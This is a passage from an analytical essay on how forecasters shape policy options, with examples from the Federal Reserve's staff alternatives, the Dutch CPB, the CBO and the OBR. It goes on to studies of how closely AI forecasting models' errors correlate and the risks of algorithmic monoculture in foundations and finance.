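None of these researchers studied a minister, a central banker or a foundation's trustees. Kahn and colleagues note that evidence is limited even for armed forces, and they chose cadets partly because the US Army draws many of its future leaders from West Point. A cadet with ten seconds to identify an aircraft is in a very different position from a general who has a week and a staff. Some research also suggests that people defer less to automation when they must answer publicly for the result, so elected leaders may follow forecasts less closely than the students did. This may not hold for the staff who choose which options to cost for those leaders, because they seldom have to answer publicly.

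## Who frames the options in public policy

A few official bodies have spent decades writing economic forecasts for governments, and some of them also write the policy options that go with the forecasts or estimate their cost. Their records can be used to test whether whoever controls the forecast also frames the options. These forecasters are all human officials working under laws and habits that AI forecasting tools lack, so their history is better evidence of where a forecaster's power comes from than of how much power a tool would have.

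### Three drafts for the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets interest rates through its Federal Open Market Committee, which normally has twelve voting members and meets eight times a year. The Federal Reserve's *Transcripts and other historical materials* describes two documents that staff economists send the members before each meeting. Tealbook A contains the staff's economic forecast, and Tealbook B sets out policy alternatives for the committee to consider. Until 2010 they were called the Greenbook and the Bluebook. The same staff select the evidence, run the models and write the options. The Federal Reserve publishes the documents about five years later.

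The alternatives are mostly drafts of the statement that the committee releases after the meeting. The staff label them from A, the most dovish (favouring lower interest rates), to C or D, the most hawkish (favouring higher ones), with the most likely choice, B, in the middle (Gáti and Handlan, *Reputation for Confidence*). The outer drafts are meant to surprise financial markets in one direction or the other (Doh, Song and Yang, 2020, *Deciphering Federal Reserve Communication via Text Analysis of Alternative FOMC Statements*). The staff thus decide what counts as moderate, which changes over time. Gáti and Handlan point out that the hawkish draft of 2018 might have passed for a dovish one in 2005.

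An option may win votes just by being in the middle. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, people split evenly between two cameras. When the researchers added a third, more expensive camera, 57% chose what was now the middle one and 22% chose the cheapest. Central bankers know more about interest rates than most shoppers know about cameras, so the effect on them is probably weaker.

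The drafts can also leave out a disagreement. In September 2019, the Federal Reserve staff's three drafts gave the same outlook for growth, jobs and inflation but different paths for interest rates, so a member who doubted the outlook had no draft to support. In April 2014, all three drafts kept interest rates near zero, though Alternative A would have kept the Fed buying $55 billion of bonds a month.

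Members make their own forecasts too, and Christina and David Romer tested whether these improve on the staff's in "The FOMC versus the Staff" (2008). For the years 1979 to 2001, they fitted the equation

outcome = *a* + *b* · staff forecast + *c* · members' forecast.

If members know something the staff have missed, *c*, the weight on the members' forecast, should be above zero. For inflation and unemployment, *c* came out close to zero and *b*, the weight on the staff's forecast, came out close to 1, so someone who had the staff's forecast could have ignored the members'. The Romers also found signs that the committee acted on its own, less useful forecasts when it set interest rates.

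Christina Romer told the Minneapolis Fed that her study with David Romer was a first pass based on limited data. Martin Ellison and Thomas Sargent later defended the committee by arguing that members were forecasting a bad case they wanted policy to withstand, not the outcome they thought most likely. If the Romers are right, though, members would do well to adopt the staff's forecast, which would give the staff much of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

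However, the staff's forecast did not settle the members' decisions. For *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2023) read the transcripts of 268 meetings from 1966 to 1990 and recorded what each participant wanted and why. All the participants had the same staff forecast, yet on average about 18% wanted an interest rate at least a quarter of a percentage point away from the one the committee chose. Many disagreed about how the economy works. Those who thought higher rates would mostly lower inflation were more willing to raise them than those who thought higher rates would mostly reduce employment.

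The staff's forecast had a large influence on the committee as a whole. It explained a good part of how the committee's preferences moved from one meeting to the next, but none of the differences between members at a single meeting, so looking only at disagreements would miss its influence. Members also cited the staff's work more than any other source, while academic research played no measurable role. They often used the staff's labels to state their own views, as when the president of the San Francisco Fed said in January 1980 that he would "come out in favor of alternative C".

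Nobody appears to have published a count of how often the committee's decision fell within the range of the staff's alternatives. *Policy by Committee* (Laarits, Matthies and colleagues, 2025) reports that the alternatives are a baseline for the discussion and that the committee often combines parts of several.

For example, at the December 2008 meeting, during the financial crisis, Alternative A set no target for the interest rate, B lowered it to between 0 and 0.25%, C lowered it to 0.5%, and D kept it at 1%. The committee chose the rate in B and took from A the idea of telling the public that rates would stay very low for some time. It added its own sentence about strained financial markets and left out the warning in A, B and C that inflation might fall too low.

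Borrowing wording from another policy alternative can matter as much as the interest rate. Doh and colleagues estimate that share prices would have risen by about 0.4%, instead of falling by 0.1%, if the committee had taken one phrase from alternative A in November 2010, a promise of low rates until at least mid-2012.

Even if the committee chose B every time, this wouldn't show that the staff were in charge, because they have to anticipate what the Chair will propose to identify the most likely draft, and Chairs usually get their way. In the data from 1966 to 1990, if the Chair wanted to raise rates by half a point, the decision moved by more than 0.4 points, while a governor's preference had about half as much effect. Ellen Meade's *The FOMC* (2005) found that the committee nearly always adopted Alan Greenspan's proposals without changing them. In discussion, members disagreed with the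 proposed interest rate about 30% of the time, but the official dissent rate was 7.5%. Howes and colleagues found that members who did dissent had less influence at later meetings.

In June 2026 the Federal Reserve's new Chair, Kevin Warsh, reduced the options before the rate-setting committee to one. When a reporter asked whether the committee had discussed a rate cut, he replied, "There was one proposal on the table." He acknowledged that the committee usually had a range of alternatives, but thought that having one had deepened the discussion, according to the *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026). The committee voted unanimously to hold rates, although another reporter noted that nine participants' own projections included a rise by the end of the year.

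Central Banking's *Banknotes* (2026) reports that the presidents of the Cleveland, Minneapolis and Dallas Feds voted for a quarter-point rise at the next meeting, in July. So a single proposal did not keep the rise off the agenda for long. In stayathomemacro's *Making a Statement*, former Fed economist Claudia Sahm recalls that many of the fights she saw at the Fed were over who controlled the editing.

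The committee can resist its staff partly because members have other sources, including the economists at each regional Fed. In December 1968, the president of the St. Louis Fed cited his staff's estimate that slower money growth would cut inflation from 4% to 2.5% and lower economic growth by only half a point. The foundation with a 10% cutoff has no such second source unless someone there runs a different tool or knows the field well enough to object.

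### Dutch parties that write for the model

Dutch political parties can ask the official forecaster, the Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB), to cost their promises before an election. The CPB has costed election programmes since 1986. It dates from 1945, and its first director was the economist Jan Tinbergen. It is part of the government but works independently, and its forecasts underlie the national budget.

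A party first turns its programme into a list of specific measures with amounts and dates. The bureau estimates what each measure would cost or raise, and trims or rejects those it thinks no government could carry out. It then uses its models to compare the whole package with a baseline in which current policy continues. The party sees provisional results in confidence and can change its list. Finally, the bureau publishes the results for all parties side by side, including the effects on the deficit, employment and the purchasing power of different households.

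Parties can revise their programmes after seeing provisional results, so they can choose policies that improve their projected outcomes in the model. Suppose a party wants to spend another €1 billion on mental health care for children, and the provisional figures show it behind its rivals on employment. It could add a cut in unemployment benefit, because in the model, lower benefits lead more people to take jobs. Its projected employment would rise, and the programme would include a cut that nobody in the party had campaigned for.

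The bureau can count the €1 billion for mental health care, but most of what it would buy, such as shorter waits and children who recover sooner, does not appear in the headline figures. The same is true of much spending on schools, policing and nature, though a separate agency has assessed the parties' environmental plans. A party that looks only at the table will therefore tend to favour measures whose benefits the model can count.

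The bureau also influences the options before anyone writes a programme. In 2015 and again in 2020, it published a catalogue of costed changes to the health system. A drafter who is short of time can pick from the catalogue, whereas an original idea takes weeks of work and may receive a disappointing estimate.

Frits Bos and Coen Teulings, who both worked at the bureau, defend this system in "The World's Oldest Fiscal Watchdog" (2013), arguing that the bureau's work helps the Dutch agree on economic policy. Costing makes it hard for a party to promise lower taxes, higher spending and a smaller deficit at once. It also gives small parties the same analysis as large ones, much as Alexander hopes cheap AI forecasts will.

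Parties can refuse to submit their programmes to the bureau, and voters don't always mind. In 2023, Geert Wilders's far-right PVV, the farmers' party BBB and New Social Contract all declined. New Social Contract's founder, Pieter Omtzigt, had criticised politicians' reliance on models in a book. The PVV came first, with 37 of the 150 seats, and the three parties formed a government with the liberal VVD, which had submitted its programme. The bureau still analysed the budget plans in their 2024 coalition agreement. In 2025 the PVV declined again and lost narrowly to D66, which had taken part.

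The CPB has more influence over parties that want a reputation for competence than over those that don't. An AI forecasting tool would have the same limit, but it would make it much easier to tailor a programme to the model. A Dutch party gets a few rounds of results from the CPB over several weeks. With a cheap AI tool, it could test a thousand versions of its programme in a night and publish the one with the best score. That version might score best mainly because of the tool's mistakes.

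### What a monopoly on the forecast was worth

The CPB is unusual. In many countries the finance ministry has written the forecast for its own budget, so the same politicians controlled the forecast and the options. Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel's "Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications" (2011) found that, across 33 countries, governments overestimated their budget balance by an average of 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. They overestimated economic growth by 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8 percentage points over the same periods. The bias was worse in booms, when ministers who expect the good years to last see no need to save.

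Frankel also found more bias among the euro countries, where treaty rules limit deficits. A government that expects to break the limit must cut spending, raise taxes or forecast faster growth, and the forecast is the easiest to change. Any organisation that ties a decision to a number creates the same temptation. If a foundation rejects proposals that score below 10%, staff who like Intercept have a reason to reword the question until it scores 11%.

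From 2000, Chile based its budget on estimates by independent panels of experts rather than by ministers, who would be tempted to inflate them. One panel estimated the long-run price of copper, the country's main export. Under this system, official forecasts were not too optimistic on average, even during booms, and Chile ran surpluses in the good years before 2008.

Many other countries have since set up fiscal councils, independent bodies that write or check official forecasts. "Independent Fiscal Councils" (2018), by Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues, counted 39 countries with one at the end of 2016. It found that having a council was associated with more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts, and with better compliance with budget rules. This doesn't prove that councils make forecasts more honest, since governments that already want honest forecasts may be the most likely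 to create one.

### A second forecaster for Congress

The US Congress once relied mainly on the president's budget office for its budget figures. In the early 1970s Richard Nixon refused to spend money that Congress had approved, and in 1974 Congress passed a budget law that created its own forecaster, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). The president kept his forecasters, so the country had two official sources of budget forecasts.

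The CBO soon contradicted presidents of both parties. One of its best-known clashes came in 1994 over Bill Clinton's health-care plan, which his administration calculated would reduce deficits by about $59 billion over six years. The CBO expected the plan to increase them by $74 billion. It also concluded that the plan's mandatory premiums belonged in the federal budget, which made the plan look like a huge expansion of government. The plan failed that year. It had many other problems, but the CBO's analysis gave its opponents a nonpartisan forecast to cite.

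Members of Congress then learned to write bills with the CBO's estimates in mind, as Dutch parties write their platforms with the CPB's in mind. The 2010 health law included a voluntary insurance scheme for long-term care that would collect premiums for five years before it paid any benefits. Because the CBO's estimate covered ten years, the scheme appeared to reduce deficits by $70 billion. The administration concluded the next year that it couldn't make the scheme work, and Congress repealed it in 2013.

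The CBO does not recommend policies, but it regularly publishes a volume of costed options for reducing the deficit. A legislator who needs to find savings in a week can look them up, while someone with an idea that the CBO hasn't costed has to wait. The CBO has influence because it did the work early, like the specialists Kingdon describes, who have proposals ready when a policy window opens.

In 2025 Republican senators changed the apparent cost of a tax bill by choosing the baseline for its forecast. The bill extended large tax cuts from 2017 that were about to expire. The CBO estimated that the final act would cost $3.4 trillion over ten years compared with existing law. The senators instead used a baseline in which the tax cuts never expired, and on that baseline the act reduced deficits by about $0.4 trillion. They did not have to dispute the CBO's arithmetic. As with the school budget,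 the result depended on the default, but here politicians could choose the default.

### Does the British forecaster run the budget?

In 2010 the British chancellor, George Osborne, set up the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) because he thought his predecessors had manipulated the Treasury's forecasts. Unlike Congress, which had added a second official forecaster, he moved official forecasting out of the Treasury, which now uses the OBR's forecast. Private institutes publish others, but the official judgment of whether the chancellor is meeting the government's fiscal rules rests on the OBR's.

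The OBR has almost no formal power to frame options. By law, it must take the government's policies into account and may not consider what alternative policies would do. Opposition parties cannot send it their programmes, unlike in the Netherlands, where parties can send theirs to the CPB.

Ministers can also try to act without an official forecast. In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng announced £45 billion of tax cuts without one from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). Investors, alarmed by both the plan and the missing forecast, sold British government bonds. The Bank of England had to step in, and Kwarteng lost his job within weeks. Parliament has since passed a law requiring the OBR to assess any measures on that scale.

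In March 2025 critics began to argue that the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) had too much power. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, had promised that taxes would cover day-to-day spending by 2029–30, and the previous autumn's forecast gave her £9.9 billion to spare. The new forecast turned this into a shortfall of £4.1 billion. Her government had just announced cuts to disability and sickness benefits, which it expected would save £5 billion a year. The OBR put the saving at £3.4 billion, and within days ministers had added further cuts. The final package restored her margin to exactly £9.9 billion.

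Reeves wrote the fiscal rule, chose to leave a small margin and decided to look for the money in benefits, although to trade unions and some Labour MPs it looked as though the OBR had set disabled people's benefits. The OBR did determine how much money she had to find, and its costing prompted the extra cuts. Even with the £9.9 billion margin restored, it gave her only a 54% chance of meeting the rule. An error of 1.5% of GDP, as in Frankel's data on governments' forecasts three years ahead, would be about £45 billion in Britain. Treating £9.9 billion as a precise target gave the forecast far more influence than its accuracy justified. That summer, a revolt by Labour MPs forced the government to drop much of the package, an option that had not come from any forecast.

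A second dispute began that autumn. The OBR cut its forecast for annual productivity growth from 1.3% to 1%, after years of being too optimistic. (Independence removes a forecaster's motive to flatter ministers but doesn't prevent honest mistakes.) In early November Reeves talked about the bad news on productivity and prepared the public for tax rises. After the budget, the OBR published a letter revealing that it had told the Treasury on 31 October that Reeves was still on course to meet her main rule, with £4.2 billion to spare, because higher wages and prices would bring in more tax. Opponents accused her of misleading the country. She denied it, saying the margin was too small and she had always needed a larger one.

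Here the politician chose which part of the forecast people heard, as Boswell would expect, but the forecaster had the standing to publish the rest. As chancellor, Reeves also more than doubled her margin, to about £22 billion, and limited the OBR's formal judgement on her rules to once a year. The March 2026 forecast therefore did not include one. Both changes make a small revision to the forecast less likely to force a change of policy.

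### Language models in government offices

Governments have begun to give language models some of the work that the Fed's staff do by hand. Most of the known examples from 2025 involve drafting or sorting options, not forecasting. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) cites a British survey that found 37% of government departments using some kind of AI and another 25% testing it. Pérez-Ortiz argues that AI should help policymakers explore several possible futures but leave the judgement to them, and warns that AI forecasts may help to bring about what they predict.

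In January 2025 the British government announced Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants. One of them, Parlex, searches decades of parliamentary debate so that officials can judge how MPs might react to a proposal. Kingdon's specialists made the same judgement from experience and dropped ideas that seemed unlikely to get through. If officials drop an idea because of what Parlex finds, their prediction of how MPs would react is never tested.

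*The Washington Post* reported in July 2025 that the US Department of Government Efficiency, which Donald Trump had set up to cut spending, had built an AI tool to go through about 200,000 federal regulations and identify those that the law did not require. The department planned to eliminate half of the regulations, though the White House said it had not approved any single plan. The housing department had used the tool on more than 1,000 sections of its rules in under two weeks. The tool drew up the list of options, but people chose the test it applied, and a search for the regulations that save the most lives would have produced a different list.

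The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to help write laws, track their effects and suggest amendments. Such a system would come close to the Fed staff's combination of roles, since it would both assess policies and propose changes to them. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that summer that he often asked ChatGPT and a French rival for a second opinion, including what others had done and whether he should think the complete opposite. Swedish critics objected that nobody had voted for ChatGPT. But his questions were meant to add options, and his staff could still tell him that the answers were bad.

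Researchers have also tried to automate the Fed's process. In *MiniFed* (2024), language models played the committee members, and another played the staff economists and drafted the policy alternatives. The simulated interest rate matched the real decision in six of eight meetings, all from 2018. The real committee raised rates at four of those meetings, so always predicting no change would have been right four times. The models' training text may also have included the 2018 decisions, so it is hard to tell how well they would predict future ones.

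If an AI tool took over the staff's work, outsiders would lose some of their ways of checking it. The Fed, the CPB and the OBR publish their main economic models, so an economist who dislikes a result can change an assumption and see what happens. The builders of the leading language models keep them private, and a vendor such as FutureSearch also keeps private its method of combining runs. However, anyone with a subscription can rerun an AI forecasting tool many times with different questions, while outsiders can't ask the Fed's staff to do the same with official forecasts, which include a lot of human judgement.

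Official forecasters also have legal duties. The CBO must estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full congressional committee approves, even when the bill's sponsors don't want an estimate. The OBR must report twice a year. No law requires a minister to ask an AI tool awkward questions or to publish the answers. A legislature could change this for official uses by fixing in advance the wording of the questions that a ministry must ask its tool before each budget.

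Official forecasters answer for their mistakes. The director of the US Congressional Budget Office testifies to Congress. In November 2025, the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility accidentally put its budget analysis online before the chancellor had delivered the budget, and its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned five days later. A committee can't summon a language model, and if it questions the vendor, the vendor can reply that the ministry chose what to ask the model.

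A ministry could make a named official responsible for each AI forecast by having them sign it and keep a record of the question, the background text and the tool's settings. British departments already have to publish descriptions of some of the algorithms they use, but these don't show what somebody typed into a tool on a particular day. A signature would help only if the official had time to check the forecast. An official who signed forty a week would be like the overloaded boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, who approves proposals because she can't study them.

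## Whether many tools amount to many independent forecasters

Congress had to create an office and hire staff to get a second budget forecast in 1974, but an alderman who doubts her transport department's forecast can now get another from a company's website. Such cheap tools may undermine the third premise of the view that forecasts set agendas, which is that decision-makers have few independent sources to compare. However, a second tool is only worth consulting if it makes different mistakes from the first. Error correlation measures how much two forecasters err in the same direction on the same questions.

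### Three companies, similar mistakes

The most direct measurement is in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a preprint from May 2026. Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had already resolved. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, coded 0 or 1, from the forecast, so a model that gave 70% to something that didn't happen had an error of +0.7.

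The correlation between two models' errors is 1 if the errors always rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude and about 0.75 for each of them with Gemini, an average of 0.77 across the three pairs. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people in forecasting crowds.

Some questions dated from 2019, so their answers may have been in the models' training data. Spiro therefore removed 154 questions on which all three models were extremely confident and correct, and the average correlation on the other 414 was 0.78. All three models also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so a council that averaged their forecasts would overestimate it too.

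Spiro suggests that the models agree because they learned from much the same public internet and their makers trained them in similar ways. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested one part of this explanation by comparing models before and after preference training, which adjusts a model towards the kinds of answers that people prefer. The training raised the error correlation between copies of the same model from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The task was a quiz about popular misconceptions, not forecasting, and the result is about copies of one model. It is therefore a better explanation of why running one tool ten times adds little than of why rival companies' models agree.

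### What three models are worth

A standard formula converts a correlation into an effective number of forecasters. Suppose *k* forecasters each have errors with variance σ² (a measure of their typical size), and every pair has error correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of their errors is *k*σ² + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*σ². Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the average forecast's error:

σ² · (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

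With *n* fully independent forecasters, it would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent forecasters. A hundred such models would be equivalent to about 1.3, and adding more could never raise the figure above 1/0.77, which is also about 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters, and a hundred are equivalent to about 4.8.

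Spiro gives a figure of 1.3 for three models, but the preprint's formula gives 1.2, so 1.3 is probably the ceiling for any number of models. Either way, asking all three is only slightly better than asking one.

A bigger problem is that everyone who forecasts a question shares its irreducible error, the part that comes from chance. Suppose two forecasters work separately on a thousand questions, each with a 30% chance, and typically miss that figure by 15 points in unrelated directions. Their errors as Spiro measures them would still have a correlation of about 0.9, because the outcomes contribute a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to both forecasters' errors, while each one's own mistakes add only 0.15² = 0.0225.

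The formula still correctly describes how much averaging would improve accuracy, since averaging can't remove luck. It is a poorer guide to whether a second tool would catch the first one's mistake, which is what the alderman wants to know. The comparison with people may also be unfair, because the range of 0.1 to 0.3 doesn't come from the same questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the more general point that the estimated agreement among AI models can almost disappear when the analyst changes the definition of independence, or the set of models and questions.

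Luck can't explain all of Spiro's result, though. On the 414 cleaner questions, the Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.100, while the models scored between 0.21 and 0.25. If luck accounts for at most 0.100, more than half of the models' error was avoidable. Some of that avoidable error came from shared ignorance, since the models answered from memory while the crowd could read the news.

### Tools that search the web

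The models in Spiro's study are old by the standards of late 2026, and commercial forecasting tools do research before they answer. FutureSearch ran newer models on questions from late 2025 and let them search a frozen copy of the web. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports Brier scores for four runs on 1,367 questions. Two runs of Claude Opus 4.6 each scored 0.130, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.141 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.152, for an average of 0.138. The mean of the four runs' forecasts scored 0.125.

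Averaging thus cut the error by about a tenth. By the formula, four forecasters would gain that much if their errors had a correlation of about 0.87, which makes them worth 1.1 independent ones. That is no better than Spiro's old models, although two of the four runs used the same model. But FutureSearch also built a better forecaster, which scored 0.119, so at least 0.019 of the average run's error was avoidable, and averaging removed 0.013 of it. Nobody knows how much lower a perfect forecaster would score. If it would score only slightly lower, then the runs correct one another quite well, and the error they share is mostly chance that no forecaster could predict.

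Some mistakes were clearly shared. In October 2025 a Nigerian university lecturers' union held a two-week warning strike and threatened an indefinite one. Claude Opus 4.6 put the chance of a nationwide strike lasting at least a week at 72%, and a second run gave 75%. The better forecaster gave 30%, because negotiations had made progress and the union usually allowed the government a few weeks after a warning. No such strike followed. A minister who had run the tool a second time as a check would have become more confident in the wrong answer. FutureSearch chose 200 questions for their difficulty, and all eight runs of the same model were on the wrong side of 50% for 89 of them, although some of those outcomes were no doubt simply unlikely.

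Combining different models helps more than combining repeated runs of one model, but some models add much more than others. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, gave five models the same research on 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 forecast much like Gemini 3 Pro, while Grok 4 and a model the researchers had trained for forecasting differed more. The best combination of five forecasts used four of the models. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered its score by about 1.7 points on a scale where 100 is perfect foresight, although Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1. The test covers one tournament and the researchers gave no margins of error, so these figures are rough.

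Other measurements also suggest strong agreement. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models' forecasts for 104 football matches had an average correlation of 0.943. This figure compares forecasts rather than errors, so some agreement is expected among any forecasters who know which team is stronger. *The Lesson*, a weak source because it is an anonymous project, reports an average error correlation of 0.87 for six small recent models.

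People, or at least those who trade on their forecasts, seem to be a better check on a tool than another tool is. In *TimeSeek* (2026), the size of ten models' errors had a correlation of only 0.19 to 0.41 with the size of the prediction market's errors on the same questions. Seven of the ten beat the market when its price was near 50%, and all ten did worse than the market on questions where traders were nearly certain. The alderman might therefore learn more from comparing a tool with a market price, or with someone who knows the buses, than with a second tool, although few markets cover bus routes.

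Someone combining tools would also do well to prefer a weaker model that makes different errors. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, trained a program to weight 15 models' forecasts and found that it gave more weight to models with independent errors than to accurate ones. The models couldn't search, and most did badly. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, found that some pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model in 11 of 16 comparisons. They chose from 1,121 pairs, so some of the winning pairs may have been lucky. Adding more models didn't consistently help. Metaculus found the same in its spring 2026 tournament, where teams of two to ten bots did about equally well and larger teams did worse as they added weaker bots.

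### Whether people have caught the errors

If the public absorbs the tools' mistakes, even human forecasters stop being an independent check. Spiro looked for this in a second study, of 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The study compared the crowd's forecast before that month with its forecast after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20, but it had also moved towards the eventual outcomes, and the models' forecasts pointed that way too. After allowing for this, the crowd moved an extra 0.23 percentage points towards the models for every 10 points between them, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

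The study had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it were real. The margin of error runs from −0.27 to 0.73 points for every 10. Even the top of that range is small compared with the effect in the city manager game, where students moved about halfway towards the advice. The test is weaker still because nobody could have consulted these particular models in February 2023, before the companies had released them. Metaculus users are also unusually good forecasters, and may be the least likely people to copy a chatbot.

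The third study compared how much people and models overestimated the probability of events in five subject areas, such as health and geopolitics. On questions that closed before ChatGPT, the correlation between the two was 0.87. In technology, for example, both overestimated by 25 points. On later questions the correlation fell to −0.28, the opposite of what copying would produce, but only 60 questions were that recent and the change could easily be due to chance.

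Spiro attributes the models' biases to the human writing they learned from. This is plausible, though five subject areas are thin evidence. If Spiro is right, a programme officer who uses a tool to check a hunch may find that the tool repeats the hunch and adds a list of sources.

### Who supplies the forecasters

Many brands of forecasting tool depend on a few companies' models. FutureSearch's best system combines multiple runs, some of them by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On the firm's latest benchmark, that system scored 0.116 and Claude Opus 5 alone scored 0.120. A customer who checks FutureSearch's forecast against Claude's is therefore partly consulting the same forecaster twice. *AI forecasting in 2026* summarises a survey of people who made bots for Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament. Of 39 makers, 34 used a frontier model, one of the most capable that the big companies sell.

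The tools also share research sources. Metaculus's own bots get their news from the AskNews service. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 tournament, also used AskNews, along with Perplexity and OpenAI's web search. Metaculus's *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, a survey of 48 other bot makers, asked about the same few services. Two bots with different models could still read the same summary of the same article and miss the same fact.

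Several companies have more control over their models. xAI and Google DeepMind enter their own systems in ForecastBench. Torchcast, which led the benchmark's early rankings in July 2026, combines models it trained itself with commercial ones, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

Others start from open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Mantic had relied on models like Gemini 3 and GPT-5 in past tournaments. It then trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions with known answers. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post by Mantic, reports that this raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with the best general models. Aitchison's test used this specially trained model, so Mantic gained a forecaster that was both accurate and different. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes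 a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), that matched gpt-oss-120b after training on questions from daily news.

Lightning Rod Labs (2026) says that its Foresight-v3 ranked fourth on ForecastBench and can run on a single graphics processor, privately in a customer's cloud. The firm sells the model, but a public benchmark supports the ranking. The firm built an earlier version, *Foresight V1 32B*, from an open model by the Chinese company Alibaba, and a separate military-strike forecaster from gpt-oss-120b.

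If Anthropic updates Claude or Google updates Gemini, the forecasts change for every customer of every tool that uses the updated model. A ministry that runs an open model on its own computers decides when to change it, but it would still inherit whatever Alibaba or OpenAI trained into the original.

### One tool at ten foundations

Computer scientists use the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal idea to a 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. They proved that an algorithm can look like the best choice to each decision-maker but leave everyone worse off than noisier, independent judgements would, because its failures affect all of them at once.

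For a project like Intercept, the danger comes from foundations sharing a cutoff. Suppose ten foundations each have a 40% chance of letting it through to their trustees. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten drop it is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. If all ten use the same tool and the same cutoff, the chance is 60%. Each foundation is no stricter than before and may be choosing better projects on average, but Intercept now has one chance of getting through instead of ten.

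Switching some of the foundations to Preseen would not have saved Intercept, because Preseen's forecast was also below 10%. A foundation that used a different cutoff, or asked what the project could do with more money, would have helped it more.

Monoculture has benefits too. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites a 2024 study by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg of markets that match applicants to places. A shared algorithm can help applicants identify viable matches, though it makes outcomes much more variable for those at high risk.

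### Shared models in finance

Financial firms have relied on common models for decades. Most of this history involves statistical software and human analysts, so it is evidence of what happens when one judgement spreads through an industry, but not of how language models behave.

BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, built a risk system called Aladdin for its own use in the late 1980s and now sells it to others. In 2020 the *Financial Times* found that only about a third of Aladdin's 240 clients had $21.6 trillion of assets on the system. Aladdin's clients included BlackRock's rivals Vanguard and State Street, large insurers, Japan's government pension fund, and the treasuries of Apple and Microsoft. The total is probably much higher today, since BlackRock alone managed about $14 trillion at the end of 2025.

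BlackRock's Aladdin software gives its users the same description of each investment, the same measures of risk, and a library of stress tests that estimate what a portfolio would lose if, for example, interest rates jumped. Clients still choose their own investments and can change the assumptions. But a risk committee with limited time will probably discuss the stress tests that the software already offers, and this is a form of agenda-setting power even if every estimate is sound. If thousands of portfolios show the same danger, their managers may also try to sell at once. BlackRock says Aladdin doesn't tell anyone what to buy, and there is no good public evidence that it has caused a crash.

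Credit ratings show what can happen when the law requires people to use a forecast. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. From 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission let brokers hold less capital against bonds that recognised agencies rated highly, and other rules used ratings to limit what banks, insurers and money-market funds could hold. Many investors stopped considering bonds rated below the cutoff, much as the trustees stop considering proposals below 10%.

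Three separate companies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, issued nearly all the ratings, and none of them expected house prices to fall sharply across the whole country. According to the official inquiry into the 2008 crisis, Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them. When investors compared two agencies' ratings, the ratings often matched and were both wrong.

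In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act ordered federal agencies to replace credit ratings in their rules with other standards of creditworthiness, which took the agencies years. Many investors still write ratings into their contracts, and state insurance regulators still rely on them, so the law ended only part of the dependence on ratings.

More competition didn't improve credit ratings either. The companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings and can take their business elsewhere. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as Fitch gained market share from the two larger agencies, ratings became more generous and predicted defaults less well. The same might happen when ministers can choose among forecasting tools, because a vendor that keeps forecasting bad results for their projects would lose the contract.

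Regulators have begun to worry about AI for similar reasons. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks, and that AI trading systems might take similar positions and make a crisis worse. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and another regulator, three companies made up 44% of the outside model suppliers that British financial firms named, up from 18% two years earlier. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks and finance ministries, warned that heavy use of the same models and hardware could produce herd-like behaviour, and acknowledged that regulators were at an early stage of monitoring it. Neither body claimed that shared AI models had already caused a crisis.

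### Forecasters that stay private

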